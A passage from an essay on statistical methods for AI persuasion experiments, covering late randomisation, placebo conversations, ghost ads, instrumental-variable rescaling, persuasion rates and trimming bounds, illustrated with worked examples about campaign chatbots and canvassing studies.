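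Dilution is also much easier to correct than selection bias. Its size depends on the share of people who engaged, which the researcher can count. If the message does nothing to people who ignore it and nobody in the control arm can read it, dividing the effect of assignment by that share recovers the effect on readers, as a later section explains. Dropping the non-readers removes dilution but introduces a selection bias of unknown size and direction, because it depends on P₁, C₀ and the number of people whose engagement would have changed, none of which the researcher can calculate from the data.

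## Designs that settle who engages before the messages differ

If people engage before the persuasive message and the control begin to differ, an analyst can safely leave out everyone who didn't engage. Suppose a chatbot sends everyone the same greeting, then discusses a candidate with half of the people who answer and recycling with the other half. Nobody's decision to answer the greeting can depend on which conversation comes next. In the bias formula from the previous section, p and c are therefore both zero, and the would-engage group and the always-engaged group are the same people.

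Engagement at this early stage is a pre-treatment variable, like age. Dropping everyone who ignored the greeting narrows the group that the result describes, but the two arms remain comparable. The computer can assign people in advance, as long as nothing they experience before engaging reveals the assignment. Nickerson (2005) argues in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* that outside the laboratory, too, a person's decision to take part must be unrelated to their condition, so neither the person nor the researcher should know the condition during recruitment.

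### Late randomisation

In late randomisation, everyone gets the same invitation and opening turns, and the software assigns a condition only once a person has replied. Suppose a campaign's chatbot sends 6,000 voters the same greeting and 600 answer. The software randomly assigns 300 to a chat about the candidate and 300 to a chat about recycling. Because the two groups are random halves of the same 600 people, comparing their later opinions gives an unbiased estimate of the persuasive chat's effect on people who answer that greeting. Those people may differ from the ones who would answer a real campaign, since a bland "Do you have a minute?" will get replies from some voters who would have ignored a text that named the candidate.

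Some existing experiments come close to this design. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes one with three groups. One group talked with a standard chatbot, another talked with a chatbot whose instructions encouraged it to make participants feel confident in the way they were leaning, and the third had no conversation. The two chatbots differed only in their hidden instructions, and participants sent the first message, using a draft they could edit. Anyone who gave up before sending it had not yet encountered either chatbot, so leaving those people out of a comparison between the two chatbots would not cause bias. Leaving them out of a comparison with the group that had no conversation could cause bias, because that group had no first message to send.

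The opening has to be identical across arms, which is easy to get wrong with a language model. The persuasion prompt in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* instructs the chatbot to say hello and then start persuading. If researchers compared that chatbot with a placebo, the arms would already differ in the first message, before the participant had typed anything. Researchers can prevent this by writing the opening turns themselves and having the software send them word for word before the model takes over.

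Waiting times can also reveal the assignment. In the contest between AI and expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people as they arrived and did not tell them whether their partner was human. But people assigned to a human waited longer and were less likely to get a partner at all, because a human had to be free, so some could have left because of their assignment before anyone wrote a message. The researchers report that neither difference altered the AI's advantage. Making everyone wait equally long would remove the need for that check.

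Late randomisation does not protect against selective dropout after the conversations diverge. Suppose 60 of the 300 people in the persuasive arm leave when the chatbot mentions the candidate, while 15 of the 300 in the other arm leave when it mentions recycling. Comparing the remaining 240 with the remaining 285 brings back the bias from the previous section. The researcher should instead ask all 600 for their final opinions. If the chat moves the 240 who stay by 5 points and does not move the 60 who leave, the average effect among the 300 is 4 points. Including the people who left dilutes the effect, but far less than assigning all 6,000 voters at the start, which would have produced a difference of 0.4 points.

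Selective dropout can still bias the comparison, because some people will leave the study altogether. In Hackenburg and colleagues' four studies, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of people given a partner did not provide the main outcome. In two of the studies, this share was lower in the AI and control arms than in the other arms. The researchers used trimming bounds, which a later section explains, to show that these differences could not account for the AI's advantage.

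### Placebo conversations

Political scientists who study door-to-door canvassing faced low engagement long before chatbots, because most people don't come to the door. In a placebo design, canvassers visit both groups in the same way and confirm who has answered before they begin either the persuasive conversation or one on an unrelated subject. Comparing the people reached in each group gives the effect of the persuasive conversation on people who can be reached at home.

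Nickerson describes a test of this design in Denver before the 2002 primary elections. The experiment randomly assigned 8,311 households to three groups. Environmental activists were to urge people in one group to vote, urge people in another to recycle, and leave the third alone. Rain and absent volunteers disrupted the work, and the activists spoke to only 283 people about voting and 273 about recycling. Of the people they spoke to about voting, 48 per cent voted, compared with 39 per cent of those they spoke to about recycling, so the estimated effect was 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.

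The estimate is unbiased only if the canvassers reach the same kinds of people in both arms, the same kinds of people drop out of both, and the placebo has no effect on the outcome. Nickerson points out that these requirements can conflict. A researcher studying a political documentary might show the placebo group the romantic comedy *Shakespeare in Love*, which is unlikely to change anyone's politics but will appeal to a different audience. The people who sit through another political documentary might be more similar, but that film could change their opinions too.

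Canvassers can avoid much of this conflict by recording that they have reached someone before they mention either subject, because the subject then cannot affect who counts as reached. The design is much less reliable if "reached" means finishing the conversation, or if canvassers know each household's assignment and try harder to reach those assigned the conversation they care about.

Researchers can check whether canvassers reached similar people in each arm by comparing contact rates and the answers that the people they reached gave in a survey before the visits. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends such a survey partly for this reason. As the previous section explained, the groups can still differ even if they pass these checks, so it is more important that canvassers record each contact before the scripts diverge.

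Broockman and colleagues followed this procedure in Los Angeles County, where volunteers tried to increase support for legal abortion. 1,982 voters completed an online survey that was mostly about topics other than abortion. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation about abortion or one about recycling. Volunteers identified the person at the door and marked them as reached before starting either conversation. The researchers sent follow-up surveys only to the people reached. The conversations about abortion had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out an increase of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in support.

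The volunteers needed to contact only about 450 voters. Broockman and colleagues calculate that a conventional design would have needed about 46,000 for the same precision. The placebo reduced the number needed, but so did the earlier survey, because it identified people who would answer a later one and because their earlier answers predicted 81 per cent of the variation in their later ones.

For chatbots, a placebo conversation can also separate the effect of an argument from the effect of talking to an AI. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with the AI about travel. Six of the experiment's twelve topics concerned how chatbots should deal with people, so using a chatbot might itself have changed participants' views on those topics. If it did, comparing the two groups shows what the political conversation added to the effect of using a chatbot, rather than its effect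 compared with no conversation.

That experiment, however, did not settle who would engage before the conditions differed. The instructions asked control participants to talk about travel, so they knew the subject before sending their first message. Someone happy to chat about travel might not have started a conversation about AI policy, so excluding everyone who never started would have risked bias.

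### How much smaller the sample can be

A placebo design also needs far fewer people than the usual alternative, which is to have no contact with the control group and divide the effect of assignment by the share of the treatment group that engaged. The next section explains this rescaling.

Let r be the share of people who engage, N the total number assigned, half to each arm, and σ² the variance of the outcome. Broockman and colleagues give the variance of each estimate of the effect on engaged people as

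rescaling: 4σ² / (N r²)

placebo design: 4σ² / (N r).

If a share r of people engage, the placebo design needs only r times as many people as rescaling to be equally precise. With rescaling, the people who don't engage dilute the measured effect to r times its full size, and detecting an effect that small takes 1/r² times as many people as it would if everyone engaged. The placebo design leaves out the people who don't engage, so the effect keeps its full size and the researcher only has to start with 1/r times as many people.

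Suppose 10 per cent of people engage and the message moves them by 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The table shows how many people each design needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

| | Rescaling, with a control group left alone | Placebo design, engaged people only |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 78,500 | 7,850 |
| People the researchers try to contact | 39,250 | 7,850 |
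| People surveyed afterwards | 78,500 | 785 |

The placebo design needs a tenth as many people assigned, and a hundredth as many follow-up surveys because the researcher surveys only people who engaged. It still needs a fifth as many contacts, because the placebo group must be contacted too. If more than half of people engage, the placebo design needs more contacts than rescaling but still fewer surveys. In one of Broockman and colleagues' examples, a quarter of people engage, each attempted contact costs $3, each survey costs $5, and the researchers survey people twice after the conversation. Adding a placebo cuts these costs by 88 per cent.

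These formulas are approximate because they assume that the engagement rate is known exactly, that the message moves everyone who engages by the same amount, and that opinions vary as much among engaged people as among everyone else. The first assumption matters little. Across six voter-turnout experiments that Broockman and colleagues checked, it changed the variance by less than 1 per cent on average.

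The Denver results fit the formula closely. In the neighbourhoods the activists visited, they reached 17 per cent of the people they tried. Nickerson also estimated the effect there by comparing the voting group with the group left alone and rescaling, which gave a standard error of 10 points, compared with 4 for the placebo comparison. The ratio of the variances is therefore 0.16, close to the contact rate of 0.17. Including the neighbourhoods the activists never visited raised the standard error of the rescaled estimate to 18 points.

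### Measuring attention beforehand

An article or email being tested may be the first thing participants see, with no shared opening before it. The researcher can still measure how attentive people are before assigning them.

One method is the mock vignette, a short neutral passage that everyone reads before the experiment, followed by factual questions about it. The passage should resemble the experimental text in length and style but be unrelated to the outcome. Political scientists who put mock vignettes before well-known survey experiments generally found larger effects among people who answered more of the questions correctly. Because everyone reads the same passage before assignment, the arms stay comparable when effects are compared across levels of attention.

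A run-in task serves the same purpose in a chatbot trial. For example, everyone might hold a short practice conversation about the weather, and only those who finish it would enter the trial. Existing experiments often already include a similar task. In the study that compared AI conversations with static messages, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their opinion and explain it in their own words before talking with the AI. An analyst could use the length of those explanations to measure how willing people were to write. A company testing a persuasive feature in its chatbot could instead limit the analysis to people who had used the chatbot in the previous month, without asking them anything.

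All these measures identify the effect of assignment on people who were attentive beforehand, who are not exactly the people who engage with the message. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people pass a mock vignette, and 70 per cent of those who pass and 30 per cent of those who fail go on to read the persuasive message. If reading it moves people by 5 points, the effect of assignment among those who passed is 3.5 points, because 180 of them never read it. The analysis also leaves out the 120 readers who failed the vignette, more than a fifth of all readers. The mismatch could be larger for a political chatbot, since someone may read carefully for a survey payment but not want to discuss a candidate with a chatbot.

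Asking questions before the experiment may also change how people respond to the message, an effect called priming. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares this risk with the risk of asking afterwards. Its example is an experiment in Kenya by Horowitz and Klaus, who tested whether a politician's promises about land appealed most to people who felt insecure about their own land. Asking about land beforehand could put the issue in everyone's mind, including the control group's, making the promises seem less effective. Asking afterwards would let the promises influence the answers. Horowitz and Klaus therefore asked a random half of participants the questions beforehand and the rest afterwards.

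Blackwell and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, researchers who ask first can't learn anything about how the speech would have affected people who had not been asked. For a yes-or-no outcome, that effect could be anywhere between −100 and +100 percentage points. But this range allows for the questions having reversed everybody's answer, which is hard to believe. They cite Albertson and Jessee, who found that where the questions were placed made little difference to the results of a question-wording experiment. They also cite Sheagley and Clifford, who found similar effects whether people answered the questions just before an experiment or in an earlier survey. Sheagley and Clifford warn against assuming that this holds for all political science experiments.

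For most trials of AI persuasion, priming seems a smaller danger than selecting people by what they did after the arms diverged. If everyone answers the questions first, random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate of the message's effect on people who have answered them, though the effect might be different without the questions. Selecting people after the arms diverge can bias the estimate even for the people in the study. Researchers can reduce priming by using a mock vignette on an unrelated subject, or by asking about opinions several weeks earlier, although Blackwell and colleagues note that some priming effects last for weeks. They can also randomise whether people answer the questions first or last, as Horowitz and Klaus did. If the effect of assignment differs clearly between the two groups, priming is the likely reason.

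### Ghost ads

When a campaign advertises online, many people in the persuasive arm never engage because the platform never shows them the advertisement. Advertisers have traditionally handled this by showing the control group a placebo advertisement for a charity and comparing the people who saw each advertisement.

*Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why placebo advertisements fail to produce comparable audiences on modern platforms. Suppose one advertisement is for luxury shoes and the other is for rescuing sea turtles. The platform learns who clicks on each, then shows the shoe advertisement to people who visit fashion sites and the turtle advertisement to people who visit nature sites. The two audiences then differ even though random assignment decided who was eligible for each advertisement. An advertisement for a political chatbot and a placebo about recycling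 would have the same problem.

A ghost ad is a record that the platform makes when it would have shown a control user the ad being tested. The user sees whatever ad would normally have taken its place. The platform simulates an auction for the space with the tested ad included, and logs the user if that ad wins. The researcher can then compare people who saw the ad with control users who would have seen it.

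A website may refuse an advertisement after the platform has chosen it, and the platform can't observe which refusals would have happened for control users. Johnson and colleagues therefore run a simulated auction for users in both arms before the real one. They compare the users selected by the simulation in each arm, whether or not the advertisement later appeared, and divide the difference by the share of selected treatment users who saw it. In their trial with an online sports retailer, that share was 99.9 per cent.

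The simulation selected 566,377 users, of whom 70.06 per cent were in the treatment arm, almost exactly the 70 per cent the researchers had assigned. The advertisements increased visits to the retailer's website by 17.2 per cent and sales by 10.8 per cent. Comparing everyone eligible would have made the variance of the estimates 5.9 to 16.4 times as large, depending on the outcome. Part of the gain in precision came from excluding anything users did before the simulation first selected them.

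The arms are comparable only on that first occasion. After seeing an advertisement, some people visit the retailer or buy something, and the platform then changes what it shows them. An analyst who compared only people with ten or more logged advertisements would again be selecting on a post-treatment variable.

Ghost ads also can't show who would have read a message, only who would have had the chance to. Johnson and colleagues say that nobody can know which control users would have clicked on an advertisement without showing it to them. This is a serious limitation for studies of chatbots. In the Meta trial described earlier, only about one in eighty of the people who saw the advertisement said anything to the chatbot. Ghost ads could identify the control users who would have seen the advertisement, but not those who would have replied, so a comparison would still dilute the effect of the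 conversation about eightyfold.

### A chatbot trial that combines a shared opening with a placebo

A shared opening and a placebo conversation work well together. To measure how much an AI chatbot that texts voters changes their opinion of a candidate, researchers could run the following trial.

1. Several weeks beforehand, voters answer a general survey in which a question about the candidate is one of many.
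2. The researchers text all these voters the same fixed message from the same sender. It says that an AI assistant would like to talk about either the local election or recycling, and asks whether they have a few minutes.
3. Anyone who agrees gets one more fixed question, such as how long they have lived in the area.
4. When a voter answers that question, the software assigns them at random to the persuasive conversation or the recycling one. The same model conducts both, with the same reply speed and message length.
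5. A week later, a different sender surveys everyone whom the software assigned, including those who left as soon as they learned the subject.
6. The researchers compare all the people assigned to each conversation and report how many replies each group sent as a separate result.

An ordinary placebo design requires the two subjects to attract the same people, which is its hardest condition to meet. The shared opening removes that requirement. With the placebo, both groups talk to an AI and differ only in what it talks about. Ending the control group's chat after the opening would also give a fair comparison, but people whose chat ended so early might be less willing to answer the final survey. Mentioning both subjects in the invitation makes it more honest and discourages replies from people who would never discuss an election with an AI.

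Suppose the researchers text 15,000 voters and split the 1,500 who answer both opening messages evenly between the two conversations. In the persuasive conversation, 600 of the 750 people stay to hear the argument and move by 5 points, while the 150 who leave don't move, so the average effect is 4 points. If 80 per cent of each group answer the final survey and the standard deviation of their opinions is 25 points, the trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. If the earlier survey predicts half the variation in final opinions, adjusting for it raises the chance to about 97 per cent. If the researchers had instead assigned all 15,000 voters at the start and compared everyone, the effect would have been 0.4 points, and the trial would have had about a 14 per cent chance of detecting it without adjusting for the earlier survey.

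The 4-point effect applies to all voters who answer the opening messages, including those who then leave. To estimate the effect on the 600 who stayed, the researchers would need a further assumption, because they can't tell which people in the recycling conversation would have stayed for the political one.

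## Dividing the effect of assignment by the share who engaged

In the trial just described, the researchers can estimate the effect on the people who stayed by assuming that the conversation had no effect on those who left. The average effect of 4 points then came entirely from the 80 per cent who stayed, so the estimated effect on them is 4 divided by 0.8, or 5 points. The researchers don't need to know for this who in the recycling conversation would have stayed for the political one.

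The method is simplest when one arm gets a message and the other gets nothing. Let r be the share of people who engage if sent the message, and τ the average effect on them. If the message does nothing to everyone else, then

effect of assignment = r × τ + (1 − r) × 0,

so

τ = effect of assignment / r.

Bloom (1984), in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, examined this kind of correction for people who are assigned to a programme but never take part. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, set out the potential-outcomes assumptions behind the correction. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by changing whether people get the treatment, and here it is random assignment. This correction estimates the complier average causal effect, which Imbens and Angrist (1994) called the local average treatment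 effect. When nobody in the control arm can engage, the compliers are the would-engage group.

In the campaign's experiment, dividing the 1.5-point effect of assignment by 0.3 gives an estimated effect on readers of 5 points. With 1,000 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the assignment effect is 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points. Dividing that by 0.3 gives a standard error of 3.7 for the effect on readers, and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.3 to 12.3. The division increases the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence that the message had any effect. With 10,000 people in each arm, the interval would run from 2.7 to 7.3.

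### When the message affects people who don't engage

The zero in the derivation comes from the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that assignment changes the outcome only through engagement. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023), in *Canonical Research Designs IV*, gives the example of using the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affects mortality. The lottery numbers were random, but some men avoided the draft by staying in school or fleeing to Canada, so a low number could affect even men who never served.

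Jones (2015) notes in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that Angrist and colleagues recommend imagining a change in a person's assignment while their treatment stays fixed. For an AI message, that means imagining a voter who won't open it and asking whether sending it could still change her opinion. It easily could, because a subject line such as "Rivera will freeze your rent" contains most of the argument, and a phone may display the first few lines of a text without recording an open. A voter may also read a chatbot's first message, accept its point and leave without replying. One who ignores a text may still resent getting her fifth that week. In the trial of AI feedback on preprints, an email about a manuscript might have reminded its author to revise it even if she never opened the link.

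If assignment moves people who don't engage by h points on average, the calculation gives

τ + h × (1 − r) / r.

The error grows quickly as engagement falls. In this table, the message moves readers by 5 points and everyone else by 0.1 points.

| Share who engage | Effect of assignment, in points | Estimated effect on those who engage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 5.2 |
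| 10% | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 0.149 | 14.9 |

In Chen and colleagues' trial on Meta, about one person in eighty engaged with the chatbot. At that rate, an effect of a tenth of a point on the people who ignored it would add 8 points to the estimated effect on those who engaged. If the campaign's text instead annoys the 700 people who don't read it and lowers their support by half a point, the effect of assignment falls to 1.15 points and the estimated effect on readers falls to 3.8.

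Analysts can't test the exclusion restriction directly, but they can calculate how large a violation would explain the whole result. For the campaign, the message would have to move non-readers by 1.5 / 0.7, or 2.1 points, which is a lot for a subject line. If 1 per cent of people engaged and the effect of assignment was 0.05 points, a shift of about 0.05 points among everyone else would be enough. No experiment of ordinary size could rule out a shift that small, so dividing by the share who engaged is much less trustworthy when engagement is very low.

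Jones illustrates two corrections with a tuition subsidy that researchers randomly assign to learn how college affects earnings. Students who would have attended anyway also get the money, which may change how much they work later. The first correction is to subtract the likely size of that effect, taken from other research, which raises an illustrative estimate of the return to college from 0.22 to 0.32. The second is to randomise a cash payment separately and measure its effect.

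For an AI email, the equivalent is a third arm that gets the same subject line above a neutral message. Comparing this arm with people who got nothing shows the subject line's effect. Better still, the researchers could use this third arm as the control. The subject line would then affect both arms equally, and the researchers could compare openers directly, because people decide whether to open the email before the two versions differ.

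The restriction is harder to defend for AI advice because people can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by the reasons given for it.

### Stricter definitions of engagement inflate the estimate

Suppose 100 of the campaign's 300 readers also reply. The message moves those who reply by 8 points and the other 200 readers by 3.5. The effect of assignment is again 1.5 points, because (100 × 8 + 200 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 1.5. Dividing by the share who read gives 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 points, the correct average for readers. If the analyst counts people as engaged only if they replied, the calculation gives 1.5 / 0.1 = 15 points, almost double the true effect on them, because it includes the change in the 200 people who read the message without replying.

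A reply is better evidence of attention, but this method assumes that the message had no effect on people below the threshold for engagement. The threshold should therefore be low enough to count everyone who took in any of the message. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) shows that reducing a graded treatment to yes or no can substantially inflate instrumental-variable estimates, because people counted as "no" may still have been affected. In Chen and colleagues' trial, requiring two statements rather than one would cut the number of people counted as engaged from 102 to 73, which would raise the estimate by 40 per cent.

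*On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) shows that counting any exposure as treatment is valid if assignment only moves people from no exposure to some. This is always true when the control group can't get the message. The estimate then averages the effect over people who read anywhere from one line to the whole message.

Using both definitions can give a range for the effect on people who replied. If the average effect on readers who didn't reply is at least zero and no larger than the average effect on those who did, the effect on people who replied is between 5 and 15 points. Nibbering and Oosterveen (2023), in *Instrument-based estimation of full treatment effects with movers*, develop formal bounds from a similar idea for people who take only part of a treatment. In one example, the effect of two years of continuous public health insurance on emergency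 visits, their upper bound is almost three times the lower.

Errors in recording engagement also change the denominator. If mail programs that block images hide 60 of the campaign's 300 readers, the estimate rises from 5 points to 1.5 / 0.24 = 6.25. Jiang and Ding show that errors in recording treatment push the estimate away from zero if they depend only on whether the person was truly treated. False opens, in which the software logs a non-reader as having opened the message, break that condition when the control group is sent nothing, because only people who were sent an email can have one. If there are 100 false opens, the estimate falls to 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75.

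### The right denominator with a placebo

Many textbooks give the denominator as the difference in engagement between the two arms. This is right when people who engage get the same treatment in either arm. Suppose a campaign puts a chatbot on its website and invites a random half of voters to use it. Twelve per cent of the invited voters and 4 per cent of the others use it, and the effect of the invitation is 0.4 points. People who would have used the chatbot anyway talk to the same chatbot in both arms, so they add nothing to this effect if the invitation doesn't change their conversations. The effect on people who used it because of the invitation is 0.4 / (0.12 − 0.04) = 5 points.

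This version needs monotonicity, which here means that the invitation doesn't put anyone off using the chatbot. Without it, the method can estimate an effect of zero for a treatment that helps everyone, as Angrist and Imbens (1995) show in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*. This happens if assignment draws in twice as many people as it puts off, but the treatment helps those put off twice as much as those drawn in. The average outcomes in the two arms are then identical.

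In a placebo trial, people who engage read the persuasive message in one arm and the placebo in the other. If the placebo is inert, reading it has the same effect as reading nothing, so engagement in the control arm doesn't affect the calculation. The effect of assignment is again the share who engage with the persuasive message multiplied by the effect on them. In the first section's table of engagement types, 30 per cent of people would engage with the persuasive message and 25 per cent with the placebo, a note about recycling. Dividing the effect of assignment by the 30 per cent alone again gives an estimate of 5 points for people who would engage with the persuasive message.

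An analyst can easily get this wrong with two-stage regression, the usual method for instrumental variables. The first stage predicts engagement from assignment, and the second relates the outcome to predicted engagement. With two arms and no other variables, this divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in engagement. An analyst who sets the engagement variable to 1 for anyone who read either message would wrongly get 1.5 / (0.30 − 0.25) = 30 points.

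If 30 per cent had read the recycling note too, the denominator would be zero. If 35 per cent had read it, the estimate would be −30 points, although the message didn't lower anyone's support. In large samples, such estimates would be statistically significant.

The mistake breaks the exclusion restriction. The 200 people per thousand who would read either message count as engaged in both arms, but assignment still moves them by 4 points because it decides whether they read a political appeal or a recycling note. They contribute 0.8 of the 1.5 points in the numerator and nothing to the denominator. The analyst should define the treatment as engaging with the persuasive message, so that treatment is zero for everyone in the control arm. A later section does this with data from Linegar and colleagues' election-rumour chatbot.

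The correct calculation still depends on the placebo having no effect on the outcome. If talking to a friendly chatbot about recycling makes people 1 point warmer towards the candidate whose campaign sent it, the control arm's average rises by 0.25 points, and the estimate for the persuasive message falls from 5 to 1.25 / 0.3 = 4.2 points. A placebo does cancel out the effect of being contacted, if both arms get the same invitation and it affects them equally.

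### Two persuasive messages

When both arms get a persuasive message, the effect of assignment has two unknown parts. Suppose 30 per cent of people read an AI's message, 20 per cent read a volunteer's, and support is half a point higher in the AI's arm. If neither message affects people who don't read it, then

0.5 = 0.3 × (effect of the AI's message on its readers) − 0.2 × (effect of the volunteer's message on its readers),

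where each effect is relative to no message. The AI's message could have moved its readers by 4 points and the volunteer's by 3.5. Both could have moved their readers by 5. Or the volunteer's message could have been more persuasive, moving its readers by 6.5 points while the AI's moved its own by 6. All three fit the data exactly.

Dividing the half-point difference by the 10-point difference in readership gives 5 points, which is right if both messages move every reader by 5 points. But this calculation assumes that the messages are equally persuasive, which is what the researcher ran the experiment to test.

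Adding a third arm that gets no message would identify both effects. If the AI's arm is 1.5 points above the third arm and the volunteer's is 1 point above it, each message moved its own readers by 5 points. But the two messages may attract different readers (see the first section). Comparing the texts on the same people requires an estimate for the always-engaged group, which dividing by engagement rates can't provide.

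### Effects per turn or per minute

Researchers who have recorded the length of each conversation can instead divide the effect of assignment by the average number of turns. Suppose a campaign texts 1,000 people and 100 of them talk with its chatbot, 50 for two turns and 50 for eight. The first two turns each move a person by 2 points and later turns do nothing, so everyone who talks with the chatbot moves by 4 points. The effect of assignment is 100 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.4 points. The average number of turns, counting everyone who was texted, is (50 × 2 + 50 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.8 points per turn, although each turn moved people by either 2 points or 0.

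Angrist and Imbens show that this figure is an average of the effects of each turn, weighted by the number of people who reached that turn only because of their assignment. In the example, 100 people reached each of the first two turns and 50 reached each of the next six, so the average is (200 × 2 + 300 × 0) / 500 = 0.8. Researchers can calculate the weights from the share of people in each arm who reached each turn, and should report them with the estimate.

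Multiplying 0.8 by ten turns would give a predicted shift of 8 points for a ten-turn conversation, but the true shift is 4. The prediction would be right only if every turn had the same effect and the people who left early would have responded to later turns the same way as those who stayed.

Angrist and Imbens illustrate the weights with American men born in the 1920s. Compulsory schooling laws kept those born in the last quarter of the year in school 0.18 years longer, on average, than those born in the first. They earned 0.9 per cent more per week, which implies a return of 5.3 per cent per year of school. But birth quarter mostly affected whether men completed the eighth to twelfth years of school, so we can learn little from the estimate about the value of college. Likewise, a per-turn estimate from a chatbot that most people leave quickly mainly measures the effect of its first few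 turns.

The per-turn estimate also needs a broader exclusion restriction, that assignment affects the outcome only through the number of turns. When the control group has no conversation, this means that the message has no effect on people who take no turns. The assumption fails when two chatbots talk differently, because assignment then also changes what each turn contains. In the contest with expert debaters, the full-speed and slowed AIs differed by 4.2 points in persuasion but by only 0.1 turns in average length, which would give 42 points per turn.

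Another problem with measuring engagement in minutes is that the recorded time includes time when a browser tab is open but forgotten. If this idle time doubles the recorded average, the estimated effect per minute halves.

Researchers can test whether longer conversations persuade more by randomising the length. For example, they could have the software end a random half of conversations after two turns, without telling people in advance, and compare everyone in the two groups. In the example above, they would find that turns three to eight made no difference, provided the abrupt ending had no effect of its own.

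### The persuasion rate

A message can't win over people who already agree with it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate in a 2007 study of Fox News to account for this, and *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) describes it as a standard way to compare results across settings. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes such as voting for a candidate. The usual formula is

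persuasion rate = (effect of assignment / difference in exposure) × 1 / (1 − y₀),

where y₀ is the share who would have said yes without the message. Exposure here means exposure to the persuasive message, so reading a placebo doesn't count.

Suppose 40 per cent of the control arm support the candidate, compared with 41.5 per cent of the people sent a message. If 30 per cent of the people sent a message read it, the complier effect is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 percentage points. Dividing by the 60 per cent who weren't already supporters gives a persuasion rate of 8.3 per cent. If 90 per cent had already supported the candidate, the same 5-point effect would have given a rate of 50 per cent.

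Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, point out that the usual formula combines the complier effect, which describes people who engage because of assignment, with y₀, which describes everyone. If 60 per cent of the readers would have supported the candidate anyway, only 40 per cent were open to persuasion, and a 5-point effect implies a rate among them of 5 / 40 = 12.5 per cent.

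Researchers can calculate this corrected figure, which Jun and Lee call the local persuasion rate, if they know both whether each person read the message and how that person answered. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 people in the control arm don't support the candidate. In the persuasive arm, 480 people neither read the message nor support the candidate. Because the message doesn't affect non-readers, the control arm should also have about 480 non-supporters who wouldn't have read it. The other 120 non-supporters would have read it. The message gained 15 supporters, which is 12.5 per cent of those 120. If the researchers know only the overall rates of reading and support, the local persuasion rate could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

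Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan that gave some people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*. Among 701 people with complete data, the subscription raised voting for the Democratic candidate for governor by 5.0 percentage points, and raised the share who read a newspaper at least several times a week by only 6.4 points. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 110 per cent, which is impossible. The local persuasion rate is 81 per cent, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 100.

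Even the corrected figure is hard to believe, perhaps because of the same problem as in the placebo trial. The study counted reading any newspaper as exposure. Someone who would otherwise have read a different paper may have switched to the *Post*, which could change her vote without changing her recorded exposure.

Jun and Lee's method also assumes that the message never turns a supporter into an opponent. Suppose 60 of 100 readers didn't support the candidate, and an AI message wins over eight of them but drives away three supporters. The complier effect is still 5 percentage points, the correct net change. But the formula gives a persuasion rate of 5 / 60, or 8.3 per cent, when the message won over 8 / 60, or 13.3 per cent, of the people it could have persuaded.

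Like the complier effect, the persuasion rate depends heavily on the share of people exposed, which researchers sometimes have to guess. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how political messages that assign blame affect donations. It reports a persuasion rate of 0.94 per cent if the messages reached everyone they could have, and 9.45 per cent if they reached a tenth of those people.

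## Bounds on the effect for people who would engage either way

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether its AI chatbot is more persuasive than its volunteers. It assigns half of a survey panel to chat with the AI and half to chat with a volunteer. In the AI group, 75 per cent finish the chat, compared with 60 per cent in the volunteer group. Under certain assumptions, the campaign can calculate the lowest and highest possible effects of using the AI instead of a volunteer for people who would finish whichever chat they were assigned. As earlier sections explained, dividing the effect of assignment by engagement rates would not answer the campaign's question, and neither would comparing the finishers.

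People who would engage either way are the always-engaged group. For some outcomes, such as the friendliness of a person's closing message, the effect is defined only for this group, because a person who walks out sends no closing message. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, describe such outcomes as "truncated by death", a name that refers to medical trials in which some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. They argue that these outcomes are not missing data, because no value exists.

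The method below works for these outcomes and also for opinions that participants hold but didn't report, which better follow-up might still recover.

### Trimming step by step

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) introduced *trimming bounds*, often called Lee bounds, to study whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme changed who had a job.

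The method assumes monotonicity, which in the campaign's experiment means that anyone who would finish the volunteer's chat would also finish the AI's. Everyone who finished with a volunteer is therefore in the always-engaged group. Those who finished with the AI include both always-engaged people and people who would have given up on a volunteer. Researchers can calculate how many would have given up but can't identify them, so they consider the two most extreme possibilities for who they are.

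Suppose the finishers' average support for the candidate is 58 out of 100 in the AI's arm and 54 in the volunteers' arm. Suppose also that the finishers' support in the AI's arm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20.

1. Compare the engagement rates, which are 75 and 60 per cent.
2. Divide the difference by the higher rate. The extra people make up (75 − 60) / 75, or 20 per cent, of the AI's finishers.
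3. Drop the 20 per cent of the AI's finishers who support the candidate most. The rest average 51, which is 3 points below the volunteers' finishers. The lower bound is −3.
4. Put those people back and drop the 20 per cent who support the candidate least. The rest average 65, so the upper bound is +11.

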